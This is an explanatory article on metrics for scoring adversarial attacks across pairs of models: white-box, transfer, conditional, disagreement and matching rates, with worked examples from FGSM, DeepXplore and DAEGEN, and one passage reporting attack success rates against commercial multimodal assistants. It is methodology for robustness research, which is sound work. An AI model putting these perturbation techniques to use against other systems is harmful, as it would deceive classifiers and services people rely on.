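# Metrics for comparing adversarial attacks across pairs of models

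## Attacks, pairs of models and the reasons to compare them

An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers most often score an attack by the share of inputs on which it succeeds against a single model. But some questions involve two models. An attacker may prepare an image on one model and use it against another, and an engineer may want to know whether a compressed copy of a model fails on images that the original gets right. Pairwise metrics cover such cases. The evaluator gives the same altered inputs to both models and counts how often both err, how often only one errs, or how often their outputs differ. The choice of count matters because two reasonable counts can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

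### One altered image

In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, then labelled it a gibbon. The two pictures look the same to a person; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints them with both labels. The original photograph is the seed, and the added pattern is the perturbation. The altered photograph is an adversarial example for GoogLeNet, but another classifier might still label it a panda.

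To find the pattern, Goodfellow and colleagues used the model's gradient. Training a classifier means reducing a loss J, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to the image x gives, for every colour value in the image, the direction of change that pushes the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the same small step ε in that direction:

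x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. Such a small step is enough because the attack changes so many values. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the steps together shift the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single value moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for roughly the same arithmetic to apply.

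Researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make to an input, because an unlimited attack could simply replace a panda image with a real gibbon image, which would make the test pointless. The change is commonly measured by L∞ or L2 distance. The L∞ distance (L-infinity, or max norm) is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

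Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack shift every value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12.2. An attack with an L2 budget of 12.2 could instead move about 148 values from one end of the scale to the other and leave the rest unchanged, which the L∞ budget forbids. A success rate therefore means little without its budget, and budgets vary. The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allows 16/255.

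An attack can also minimise the distance. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and described an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. An attack is called targeted if the label is chosen in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

### What the attacker has access to

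In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. This strong assumption is mainly used to test a model against the worst case. FGSM is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient. Its repeated form, I-FGSM, is also white-box, and it takes several smaller steps and trims the result back to the budget after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related attack, is a common baseline.

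A black-box attacker has no such view of the model and may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. In a score-based attack, the outputs include the model's confidence in its labels. The attacker can make small changes to the image and keep those that lower confidence in the correct label, or use many outputs to estimate the gradient. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only a label, so the attacker learns only whether an altered image is classified differently. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box cases fall between the two extremes, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

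A transfer attack can work without queries to the model under attack. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a different model, called the source model, and submits the resulting images to the target model. Papers also call the source model the surrogate or substitute, and the target model the victim. (The target model is unrelated to the target label of a targeted attack.) An attacker who trains a source model on separate data relies partly on luck, according to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Querying the target and training the source to mimic its outputs makes success more likely.

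The term "black-box" covers attacks that query the target model and attacks that don't, so a black-box success rate alone doesn't show whether the attacker sent a thousand queries or none. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested one method with and without queries on three commercial models that take images and answer in text. Without queries to the target, the attack succeeded on 93% of image pairs against GPT-5 and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 121 queries per image, it succeeded on 97% and 70%.

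### Transfer

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer as an adversarial example fooling the target model, given that it fools the source model. FGSM does not guarantee transfer, because it uses the gradient of only one model. Transfer still happens, and Szegedy and colleagues documented it early on. They made adversarial examples for each of six small classifiers of handwritten digits and tested each set on the other five. Error rates on those other models ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

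The direction of transfer made a large difference. Examples made for one simple linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers 2% of the time, whereas examples made for that network fooled the linear classifier 28.9% of the time. The average size of the perturbation was nearly equal in the two sets, so a larger budget does not explain the gap. Some of the other figures make the attack look more effective than it was. One heavily constrained classifier misread 21.2% of the unaltered digits and between 21.1% and 24.8% of the digits in four of the five sets made for other models, so most of its errors on those four sets had little to do with transfer.

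An attack's success on the source model is also a poor predictor of its success on other models. Wang and colleagues ran many attacks on one source model, the image classifier ResNet-50, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on twelve other systems, five of which had defences. The table gives the success rates of two attacks on the source and on two undefended targets.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
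|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |

I-FGSM is about twice as good as FGSM on the source model but worse on all twelve others. A common explanation is that the extra steps overfit the perturbation to the source. Many of the remedies that Gu and colleagues survey counter this overfitting, for example by randomly resizing and padding the image during the search.

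The choice of target model can also reverse a ranking. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, an earlier method called M-Attack scored 96% on GPT-5, and their query-free attack scored 93%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack scored 9% and the query-free attack scored 64%. The tests used 100 image pairs, so the three-point gap on GPT-5 could easily be chance, but the gap on Claude could not.

### Differential testing

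The other idea behind pairwise scores comes from software engineering. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how C compilers were tested at the computer maker Digital. A machine can generate millions of random test programs, but there is usually no oracle, or source of right answers, to check the results against. McKeeman instead ran the same test on several comparable compilers. If one gave a different result from the rest, it might have a bug. These random tests found one compiler that could not read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros and another that crashed on the constant 1E1000.

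A difference is not always a bug. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct. The method can also miss errors common to all the compilers. Digital's system, for example, discarded a test when every compiler ran to completion and the outputs matched.

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how engineers at Google test in the same way, running two versions of the software on one input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to neural networks, where oracles are just as scarce because people have to label test images by hand. Pei and colleagues reasoned that if one self-driving system steers left and the others steer right on the same picture, one of them is probably wrong, and nobody needs to label the picture to find that out.

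DeepXplore deliberately searches for inputs on which networks disagree. In one example, two networks that tell cars from faces both correctly identify a red car. The program then uses the gradients of both networks to change the image step by step, raising one network's confidence that it shows a car and lowering the other's. It also favours inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle, because searching for differences alone might keep exposing the same fault. The changes can be plainly visible, such as altered lighting or a blocked patch of the picture, because the second network replaces a human check. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 models this way. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, into a guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

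A differential attack searches against two models at once for an input on which they differ, while a one-model attack searches against a single model. In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) introduced DAEGEN, a differential attack that needs no gradients. It changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, queries both models, and keeps the change if the outputs move further apart and the image stays close enough to the seed. They call each result a difference-inducing adversarial example and describe it as "a point-wise failure of transferability".

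### Opposite aims, and who needs the score

Pairwise scores are difficult to interpret because the same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Suppose that two classifiers both label a seed image "panda", and after an attack both label it "gibbon". This is a complete success for a transfer attacker but a failure for a differential tester, who is looking for inputs on which the models disagree. If only the first classifier changes its label to "gibbon", the transfer attacker has failed and the differential tester has succeeded.

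The same reversal can affect whole attacks. Suppose one attack fools both models on 80 seeds out of 100 and the source model alone on another 10, while a second attack fools both on 30 and the source alone on 60. Each fools the source model 90 times. The first attack is far ahead if we count shared failures, and the second is ahead by about as much if we count cases in which exactly one model fails. Which attack is stronger depends on what it will be used for.

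An attacker without access to the target can check that an attack works on the source model before sending it, but needs to know how well that success predicts success on the target. Strictly, fooling the source model matters only as a means to fooling the target. Some people in this position have protective aims. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists hardening CAPTCHAs and shielding faces from recognition among the uses of such perturbations, and in many of these uses nobody knows in advance which model will process the picture. The paper's evaluation includes GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and outsiders have no access to the gradients of any of them.

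An engineer who has compressed a model wants to find the inputs on which the copy departs from the original. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers with quantized versions, which store each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone or camera. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 70.1%, but only the original classified 1,510 images correctly and only the quantized version classified another 925 correctly, together 8.1% of the test images. The accuracy gap reflects only the difference between those two counts, so it misses most of these disagreements. An ordinary attack on the compressed model does not help much either, because it tends to transfer to the original. When Hao and colleagues ran PGD on the quantized ResNet-50, the original often failed as well. They therefore designed an attack, DIVA, to fool the compressed model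 but not the original.

An evaluator who ranks attack techniques needs one scale for all of them. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and found that some failed to beat established baselines once every method ran under the same settings, which suggests that earlier comparisons were unfair. Comparing one-model attacks with differential attacks is harder still, because the two kinds search for different things. Matos Júnior and colleagues compared DAEGEN with two one-model attacks by running each of the two on a single network and then running the resulting images through a second network. They counted every image on which the networks' outputs differed as a difference-inducing input.

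## The possible outcomes on two models and the rates computed from them

All pairwise scores are computed from the same few counts. To get these counts, an evaluator starts with clean-correct seeds, which are inputs that both models label correctly before any attack. The evaluator runs the attack on each seed against source model A, then has A and target model B label the altered inputs. Since both models labeled every seed correctly, any error on an altered input comes from the alteration.

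### Five outcomes

An altered input may fool neither model, only A, only B, or both. If it fools both, the models may give the same wrong label or different wrong labels. The table shows invented counts for two attacks, P and Q, each run on the same 1,000 seeds.

| Outcome | Symbol | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools neither model | n | 50 | 300 |
| Fools only A | a | 150 | 650 |
| Fools only B | b | 0 | 0 |
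| Fools both, same wrong label | s | 500 | 20 |
| Fools both, different wrong labels | d | 300 | 30 |

Each rate below adds some of these counts and divides by the total N, here 1,000, or by part of it.

| Rate | Formula | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box success | (a + s + d) / N | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Transfer success | (b + s + d) / N | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Joint transfer | (s + d) / N | 0.80 | 0.05 |
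| Conditional transfer | (s + d) / (a + s + d) | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Disagreement | (a + b + d) / N | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Evasive success (A fooled, B correct) | a / N | 0.15 | 0.65 |

P scores higher on white-box success and on all three transfer rates. Q scores higher on disagreement and evasive success.

The white-box success rate shows how often the attack defeats A, and B has no effect on it.

The transfer success rate measures how often an attacker fools B by sending it every altered input, whether or not the input fooled A. It includes inputs that fool only B, which are absent from the example but occur in real attacks. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM's success rate was 5.4 points higher on VGG-16 than on its source, so at least 5.4% of the images fooled VGG-16 but not the source. The joint transfer rate counts only inputs that fool both models. For both P and Q, the two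 rates are equal only because b is zero.

### Disagreement and evasive success

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines disagreement as the share of inputs to which two models give different labels, and lists churn, jitter and Hamming prediction difference as other names for it. Disagreement can be computed without correct labels, so it suits differential testing. Matos Júnior and colleagues score attacks with a version they call the Differential Success Rate.

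Two models disagree when only one is wrong or when both are wrong but give different labels. For attack P, both models are wrong on 300 of the 450 inputs on which they disagree. For attack Q, A alone is wrong on 650 of the 680. A tester who only wants to find faults may not mind combining the two cases, since at least one model is wrong in each. In a two-class task, there is only one wrong label, so d is always zero and the models disagree only when exactly one is wrong.

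The evasive success rate is the fraction of inputs that fool one chosen model while the other stays correct. It suits an engineer checking a compressed model against the original. The evaluator has to specify which model is meant to fail. If it is A, the rate is a/N, which is 0.15 for attack P and 0.65 for attack Q. If it is B, the rate is b/N, which is zero for both attacks.

White-box success and transfer success are not enough to work out the disagreement rate. The full relation is:

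disagreement = white-box success + transfer success − 2 × joint transfer + d/N

For P this gives 0.95 + 0.80 − 1.60 + 0.30 = 0.45. A paper that reports only how often each model fails leaves out how often both models fail on the same input and how often their wrong labels differ in those cases.

The two success rates do limit disagreement, however. It cannot be lower than the difference between the two models' error rates, or higher than their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Klabunde and Lemmerich used these limits to rescale disagreement, so that 0 is the lowest value the error rates allow and 1 the highest. On the altered inputs, disagreement can range from 0.15 to 1 for P, but only from 0.65 to 0.75 for Q. P now has the higher rescaled score, at about 0.35 compared with 0.30 for Q.

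I would not take this as a reason to rescale when ranking attacks. Q's disagreement is high almost entirely because A fails far more often than B, which is what a differential tester wants. Rescaling is more useful for measuring how similar two models are after accounting for how often each is wrong. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a simpler correction, which divides disagreement by one model's error rate. The result depends heavily on which model the evaluator picks. For Q, it is 0.97 with A's error rate and 13.6 with B's.

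### Joint and conditional transfer

The joint and conditional transfer rates have the same numerator, the inputs that fool both models. The joint rate divides it by all seeds, and the conditional rate divides it by the seeds on which the attack fooled A. It follows that:

joint transfer = white-box success × conditional transfer

For P, 0.95 × 0.84 is 0.80. For Q, 0.70 × 0.07 is 0.05.

*TRS* (2021) uses the joint form, counting an altered input as transferable if both models label the seed correctly and both mislabel the altered version. The paper presents a method for training an ensemble, a group of models that decide together, so that an adversarial example for one member is unlikely to fool the others. The joint form is sensible for an ensemble's owner, who cares how many inputs fool several members at once.

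Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, prefers the conditional form. The joint rate depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack works on the source, so a change in any of these can look like a change in transfer. A theorem in *TRS* illustrates this with a lower bound on the joint rate for a targeted attack that fails on the source with probability at most α. The bound starts from 1 − α and subtracts the error rates of both models on unaltered inputs. It also includes terms for the models' smoothness and the similarity of their gradients, which are the theorem's main subject.

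Computing the joint rate over clean-correct seeds removes most of its dependence on the models' accuracy. Suppose two models are both right on 700 of 1,000 inputs, and an attack fools both on 560 of those 700. The joint rate is 0.56 over all inputs and 0.80 over the clean-correct seeds. If two less accurate models are both right on 500 inputs and the attack fools both on 400 of those, the joint rate falls to 0.40 over all inputs but is still 0.80 over the clean-correct seeds.

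The joint rate still depends on attack strength, which can hide a real effect. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained groups of three ResNet-18 classifiers while limiting how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. Tighter limits made each classifier harder to fool but also raised the conditional transfer rate between classifiers. If, for example, white-box success fell from 0.90 to 0.45 while conditional transfer rose from 0.40 to 0.60, the joint rate would fall from 0.36 to 0.27. A researcher who looked only at the joint rate would not notice that the models' remaining weaknesses had become more alike. The owner of the ensemble would still have reason to prefer the tighter limits, because fewer inputs would fool both models.

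The conditional rate also has a drawback. Each attack's rate is computed only on the seeds where it fools A, so a difference between two rates can reflect the seeds as well as the attacks. If a third attack, R, fools A on only 20 of the 1,000 seeds, and 18 of those altered inputs also fool B, its conditional transfer rate is 0.90. That is higher than P's 0.84, although R fools B on fewer than 2% of the seeds and P fools B on 80%. R's 20 seeds may have been easy, for example blurred pictures that almost any change would cause to be misclassified. P's rate covers 950 seeds, most of them presumably harder.

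An attacker can raise one rate at the expense of the other by changing a single setting. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack has a confidence parameter, κ, that sets how far the score of the wrong label must exceed the scores of all other labels before the search counts as a success. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran this attack, among others, on 18 image classifiers. They report that a larger κ usually improves transfer but makes the attack fail more often on the source model. With κ at 40, its success rate on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small classifier, was close to zero, even though other measures showed this classifier to be one of the easiest of the 18 to attack. A conditional rate leaves out all those failures, so it should never appear without the white-box success rate and, preferably, the number of examples in the denominator.

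### The same attacks under two denominators

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, scored the same attacks in both ways. They used four closely related image classifiers and altered 1,000 randomly chosen images per run, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They defined the transfer rate as the share of images that the target mislabelled, counting only those that the source labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They also reported the target's error rate on all 1,000 altered images.

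The table shows their results for transfer from one copy of the Inception v3 classifier to another copy trained from a different random start. The basic iterative method is another name for I-FGSM. The iterative least-likely method also takes small steps, but it pushes the image towards the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Source's error rate | Target's error rate, all images | Transfer rate, images that fooled the source |
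|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 32% | 13% |

FGSM leads the basic iterative method by ten points in the last column and by one point in the column before it. Across all twelve pairings of a source with a different target, FGSM is ahead by both rates, with an average lead of about 15 points in the transfer rate and about 5 points in the error rate on all images.

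Part of the difference comes from images that the models got wrong before any attack. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered images. Assuming the attacks left those images mislabelled, FGSM newly fooled the source on about 43% of all images and the basic iterative method on about 56%. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives about 24% and 26%. By this rough estimate, the basic iterative method produced slightly more images that newly fooled the source and also defeated the target, because its stronger performance on the source made up for its lower transfer rate. The remaining errors in the all-images column include many that the target would have made anyway, which is also how the iterative least-likely method can have an error rate of 32% and a transfer rate of only 13%.

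According to Kurakin and colleagues, the transfer rate fits an attacker who tests every image on the source first and sends only those that fooled it, while the error rate on all images fits an attacker who alters every available image and wants as many errors as possible. The error rate on all images is more relevant if sending an image takes little effort, but if each failed attempt risks detection, the attacker will filter and the transfer rate should be used. The paper's conclusion that one-step attacks are best for black-box use is therefore much better supported for an attacker who filters.

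When an attack fools the source almost every time, the choice between the joint and conditional rates matters much less. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. In such a case the two rates rise almost in step.

### One name for different rates

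Papers often use one name for several of these rates. Gu and colleagues call the "fooling rate" the most popular measure of transfer and define it as the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the target, which is the conditional transfer rate. But the same survey's glossary defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, whether or not they fool the source. Attack P would score 0.84 under one definition and 0.80 under the other.

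Su and colleagues divide by all the examples made on the source, including those that failed to fool it. They report results for 306 ordered pairs of models in a grid, with the source in the rows and the target in the columns. The diagonal holds the white-box success rates. In a grid of conditional rates, every diagonal entry is 100% by definition, so the diagonal shows which kind of rate a grid reports.

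The choice of seeds also differs from paper to paper.

| Work and its term | Inputs it starts from | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, "transfer rate" | Source right on the seed | Target wrong | Examples that fooled the source |
| Kurakin and colleagues, "error rate" | All images | Target wrong | All images |
| Su and colleagues, "error rate" | Source right on the seed | Target wrong | All examples made on the source |
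| *TRS*, "transferability" | All inputs | Both right before, both wrong after | All inputs |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, "transferability rate" | Both right on the seed | Both wrong | Examples that fooled the source |

In the rows that require only the source to classify the seed correctly, the target may have been wrong before the attack, and the count includes that error as a transfer. Su and colleagues repeated their main robustness analysis on the 327 images that all 18 classifiers labelled correctly and found the same trends. However, that analysis covered how accuracy relates to the size of perturbation an attack needs, not the transfer grids.

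Some researchers also combine the two directions of transfer into one number. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure by Hwang and co-authors that starts from inputs both models get right. Each model serves as the source in turn, and the measure is the logarithm of the average of the two transfer success rates. This is a reasonable measure of how similar two models are, but it hides any difference between the two directions. For the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, the rates were 2% one way and 28.9% the other, so the average of about 15% is far from both. An attacker who can run only one of the two models needs the rate for transfer from that model to the other.

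### Targeted attacks and the matching rate

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, so counting errors is not enough. Su and colleagues measure targeted transfer by the matching rate, the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that the target model classifies as the chosen label.

The matching rate depends on which wrong label the attacker wanted, which the five outcomes above do not record. Suppose that P and Q are targeted attacks and that every altered input that fools A gets the chosen label from A. Then the inputs in the same-label row are the matches, and the matching rate is s/N, which is 0.50 for P and 0.02 for Q. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) calls it "untargeted" transfer when the source gives the chosen label and the target gives some other wrong label. Under the same assumption, these are the inputs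 in the different-labels row, and there are 300 for P and 30 for Q.

The joint and conditional forms both have targeted versions. The joint version in *TRS* requires both models to give the chosen label. The conditional version used by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny includes in its denominator only the examples to which the source model gave the chosen label, which can be very few. In the tests by Su and colleagues, targeted FGSM succeeded on the source model itself less than 3% of the time at every setting, so a conditional rate from one of those runs would be computed from fewer than 30 of the 1,000 images.

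Matching is much harder to achieve than an arbitrary error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, generated attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on three other classifiers. They used a budget of 16/255 and 500 images that every model had labelled correctly. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, caused errors on the other models 71.9% of the time on average when any wrong label counted, but only 11.7% when it had to produce a chosen label. Targeted PGD produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 for 99.4% of the images, but never on the other three models.

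Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that some untargeted success at large budgets doesn't come from shared weakness. A perturbation of 16/255 can damage the picture enough that many models misclassify it for unrelated reasons, but general damage is unlikely to lead two models to the same chosen label out of a thousand. This is a good reason to report the matching rate. However, the drop from 71.9% to 11.7% doesn't show how much of the untargeted success came from damage, because a shared weakness could cause both models to misclassify the picture without leading them to the same wrong label.

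Evaluators sometimes use a looser matching rate. Su and colleagues report a top-5 version, which counts a match if the chosen label is among the target model's five highest-ranked labels. An example can then count as a successful transfer even when the target model still ranks the correct label first. The top-5 matching rate therefore doesn't count errors and isn't comparable to the other rates in this section.

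Ranks can also add detail to the untargeted rates, which count an altered image the same whether it pushes the correct label down to second place or to fortieth. Gu and colleagues describe a measure called interest class rank, which for an untargeted attack is the correct label's position after the attack. A position further down the ranking means the attack moved the target model further from the right answer.

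### Dividing by the target's own white-box success rate

A low transfer success rate can mean that the attack transfers poorly, or that the target is hard to fool with any attack. To separate the two, Wang, Zheng and colleagues define a normalised transfer success rate:

normalised transfer success = transfer success from A to B / white-box success on B

Computing the denominator requires an extra run of the same attack directly on B. The conditional transfer rate instead adjusts for how well the attack did on A. An older measure, which Gu and colleagues attribute to Liang and colleagues, has the same form but uses losses instead of error counts. Its numerator is the change in the target's output caused by a perturbation made on the source, and its denominator is the change caused by a perturbation made on the target.

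The next table shows the effect of normalising. All four classifiers involved had undergone adversarial training, meaning their developers included adversarial examples in the training data to make them harder to fool. The attack was untargeted PGD with a budget of 4/255, and the source was a Swin-B classifier.

| Target | Transfer success | White-box success on the target | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
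| ConvNeXt-B | 2.2% | 14.2% | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 32.2% | 0.22 |
| ViT-B | 13.6% | 42.0% | 0.32 |

Transfer success is about six times as high on ViT-B as on ConvNeXt-B, but the normalised rate is only about twice as high. Much of the gap in transfer success arises because PGD succeeds less often against ConvNeXt-B even when it attacks that model directly.

Normalising works less well for comparing attacks, because each attack's transfer rate is divided by its own white-box success rate on the target. With Swin-B as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, OPS had a transfer success rate of 8.2% and PGD 7.0%, a difference of six images out of 500. But OPS is the weaker white-box attack and fooled ResNet-50 directly only 13.4% of the time, so its normalised rate is 0.61, nearly three times PGD's 0.22. Most of this apparent advantage comes from OPS's poor performance when it attacks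 the target directly. One remedy is to divide both transfer rates by the white-box success rate of the strongest attack available. Using PGD's 32.2% as the common denominator gives 0.25 for OPS and 0.22 for PGD, which fairly reflects the small difference between them.

A small denominator also makes the ratio unstable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one. P2FA, another attack designed for transfer, succeeded on 0.6% of images (three) and PGD on 0.4% (two). Their white-box success rates on the trained model were 2.0% (ten images) for P2FA and 32.2% for PGD. The normalised rates are therefore 0.30 and about 0.01, a ratio of 24 to 1, even though the attacks' transfer success differed by only one image. If the white-box rate on the target is zero, the normalised rate is undefined, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues omit it.

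The normalised rate can exceed 1, so it is not a share of anything either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about pictures, with a budget of 16/255. Adversarial images made on a system with an image encoder called TeCoA succeeded 34.8% of the time against a system with one called SimCLIP, while images made on the SimCLIP system itself succeeded 33.2% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. The difference is eight successes in 500 samples, which could easily be chance. But a ratio above 1 can also be real, because a white-box attack is a search and can miss adversarial images that a search on another model happens to find. The denominator measures how well one attack did against the target, so a stronger white-box attack would lower the normalised rate without any change in transfer.

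## Scoring one-model and two-model attacks by the same rate

The rates above suit an attack that is run on model A and then tested on model B. A differential attack queries both models throughout its search, so neither is the source in the usual sense. To rank it against single-model attacks, an evaluator needs a definition of success that applies to both kinds. Matos Júnior and colleagues count a success when the two models disagree on the altered input, and they base their Differential Success Rate (DSR) on this definition.

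### How DSR works

Take two models m₁ and m₂, a set of seeds X₀ and an attack t. For each seed x, t(m₁, m₂, x) is 1 if the attack finds an altered input on which the models differ, and 0 if it doesn't. The DSR for the pair is the average over the seeds:

DSR(t, m₁, m₂, X₀) = (1 / |X₀|) · Σ t(m₁, m₂, x), summed over all x in X₀

An attack that finds a disagreement for 73 of 100 seeds has a DSR of 0.73. Finding more disagreements for the same seed doesn't raise the DSR. Matos Júnior and colleagues give each attack a single score by averaging its DSR over all the pairs of models in the test.

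A one-model attack cannot take two models as input, so it needs a separate rule. The evaluator runs the attack on model a, saves the altered input x′, and then shows x′ to model b:

score for seed x = 1 if a(x′) ≠ b(x′), and 0 otherwise

On clean-correct seeds, this is the disagreement rate from the previous section. The order of the models matters for a one-model attack, because an image made on a differs from the one the attack would have made on b. Five models therefore give 20 scores for a one-model attack, but only 10 for DAEGEN, which treats the two models alike.

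### What DAEGEN searches for

DAEGEN's pixel-by-pixel search is a form of hill climbing. It gives each chosen pixel a random new value and keeps the change only if it raises a score:

Ω(x, x′) = |f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖

The first term is the gap between the two models' outputs. The second penalizes L2 distance from the seed, weighted by the constant c. When c is zero, there is no penalty for visible changes. The search ends when DAEGEN succeeds or runs out of queries.

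Suppose both models label a seed "panda", with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88. Changing one pixel lowers these to 0.86 and 0.78. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.08, so DAEGEN keeps the change unless the distance penalty cancels the gain. The next change lowers the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.70. Both models now give the right answer a lower probability, so an attack on either model alone would have kept the change, but DAEGEN rejects it because the gap has shrunk to 0.05.

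Matos Júnior and colleagues write that DAEGEN needs only each model's top label and its probability. The gap between the two probabilities can guide the search, but deciding whether the search has succeeded requires comparing the labels. If both models output "gibbon", one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.5, the gap is 0.4 even though they agree. The gap can also be zero when they disagree, for example if one outputs "panda" and the other "gibbon", each with probability 0.8.

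The two one-model attacks in the comparison, Simba and Tremba, search differently. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced Simba, which picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as a single pixel or a wave pattern across the image. It then takes a small step forwards or backwards, whichever lowers the model's probability for the correct label. Huang and Zhang (2019) introduced Tremba in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*. They first trained a generator, a network that turns an image into a perturbation, to fool four classifiers, including VGG16. Tremba then attacks a new model by searching only among the perturbations the generator can produce. The search needs few queries because patterns that fool the four training models are likely to fool other models.

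### The results against Simba and Tremba

Matos Júnior and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19. They ran every attack on the same 100 randomly selected images, with a limit of 10,000 queries, and stopped each run at its first success. (Their table of averages carries the label MNIST, the name of a set of handwritten digits, but their description of the experiment makes clear that the images came from ImageNet.)

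| Attack | Models it queries during the search | DSR | Mean L2 distance | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAEGEN | Both | 0.992 | 5.9 | 950 |
| Tremba | One | 0.769 | 11.2 | 424 |
| Simba | One | 0.731 | 3.1 | 559 |

DAEGEN came first on every pair. It scored 1.0 on half of them and never less than 0.977. Tremba exceeded 0.9 only once, with images made on VGG16 and shown to MobileNetV2.

The distances partly reflect how each attack limits its changes. Simba's directions are at right angles to each other, so T steps of size ε cannot move an image further than ε√T, a bound given in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). A hundred steps of 0.2 give an L2 distance of at most 2. Tremba caps the change to each value but does not minimize the L2 distance. Huang and Zhang set that cap at 0.03125 for ImageNet, on a scale from 0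 to 1. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by the full cap would give an L2 distance of 12.1, not far above the 11.2 in the table. Tremba's large distance is therefore roughly what we would expect from its cap, and is little evidence of how well it searches.

Simba's scores depend mostly on the source model. They range from 0.822 to 0.842 when the source is MobileNetV2 and from 0.613 to 0.649 when it is VGG19, whichever model comes second. An attack whose perturbations rarely affect the second model would produce this pattern, because its DSR would be close to its success rate on the source.

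### The results against DeepXplore and DLFuzz

A separate experiment compared DAEGEN with two white-box tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz. The models were three handwritten-digit classifiers and three networks that output a steering angle. DeepXplore has three settings, which change the lighting, cover one patch of the picture or black out many small patches. DAEGEN was allowed up to 50,000 queries per seed.

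| Tool | DSR, digits | DSR, driving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 0.732 | 0.366 |
| DeepXplore, one patch | 0.831 | 0.927 |
| DeepXplore, small patches | 0.624 | 0.070 |
| DLFuzz | 0.918 | not run |
| DAEGEN | 1.0 | 1.0 |

DAEGEN was also the fastest, taking 0.4 seconds per digit while every other tool took more than 5 seconds. Its digit images were further from their seeds than those of DLFuzz and two of the DeepXplore settings. Matos Júnior and colleagues attribute this partly to DAEGEN stopping at the first success.

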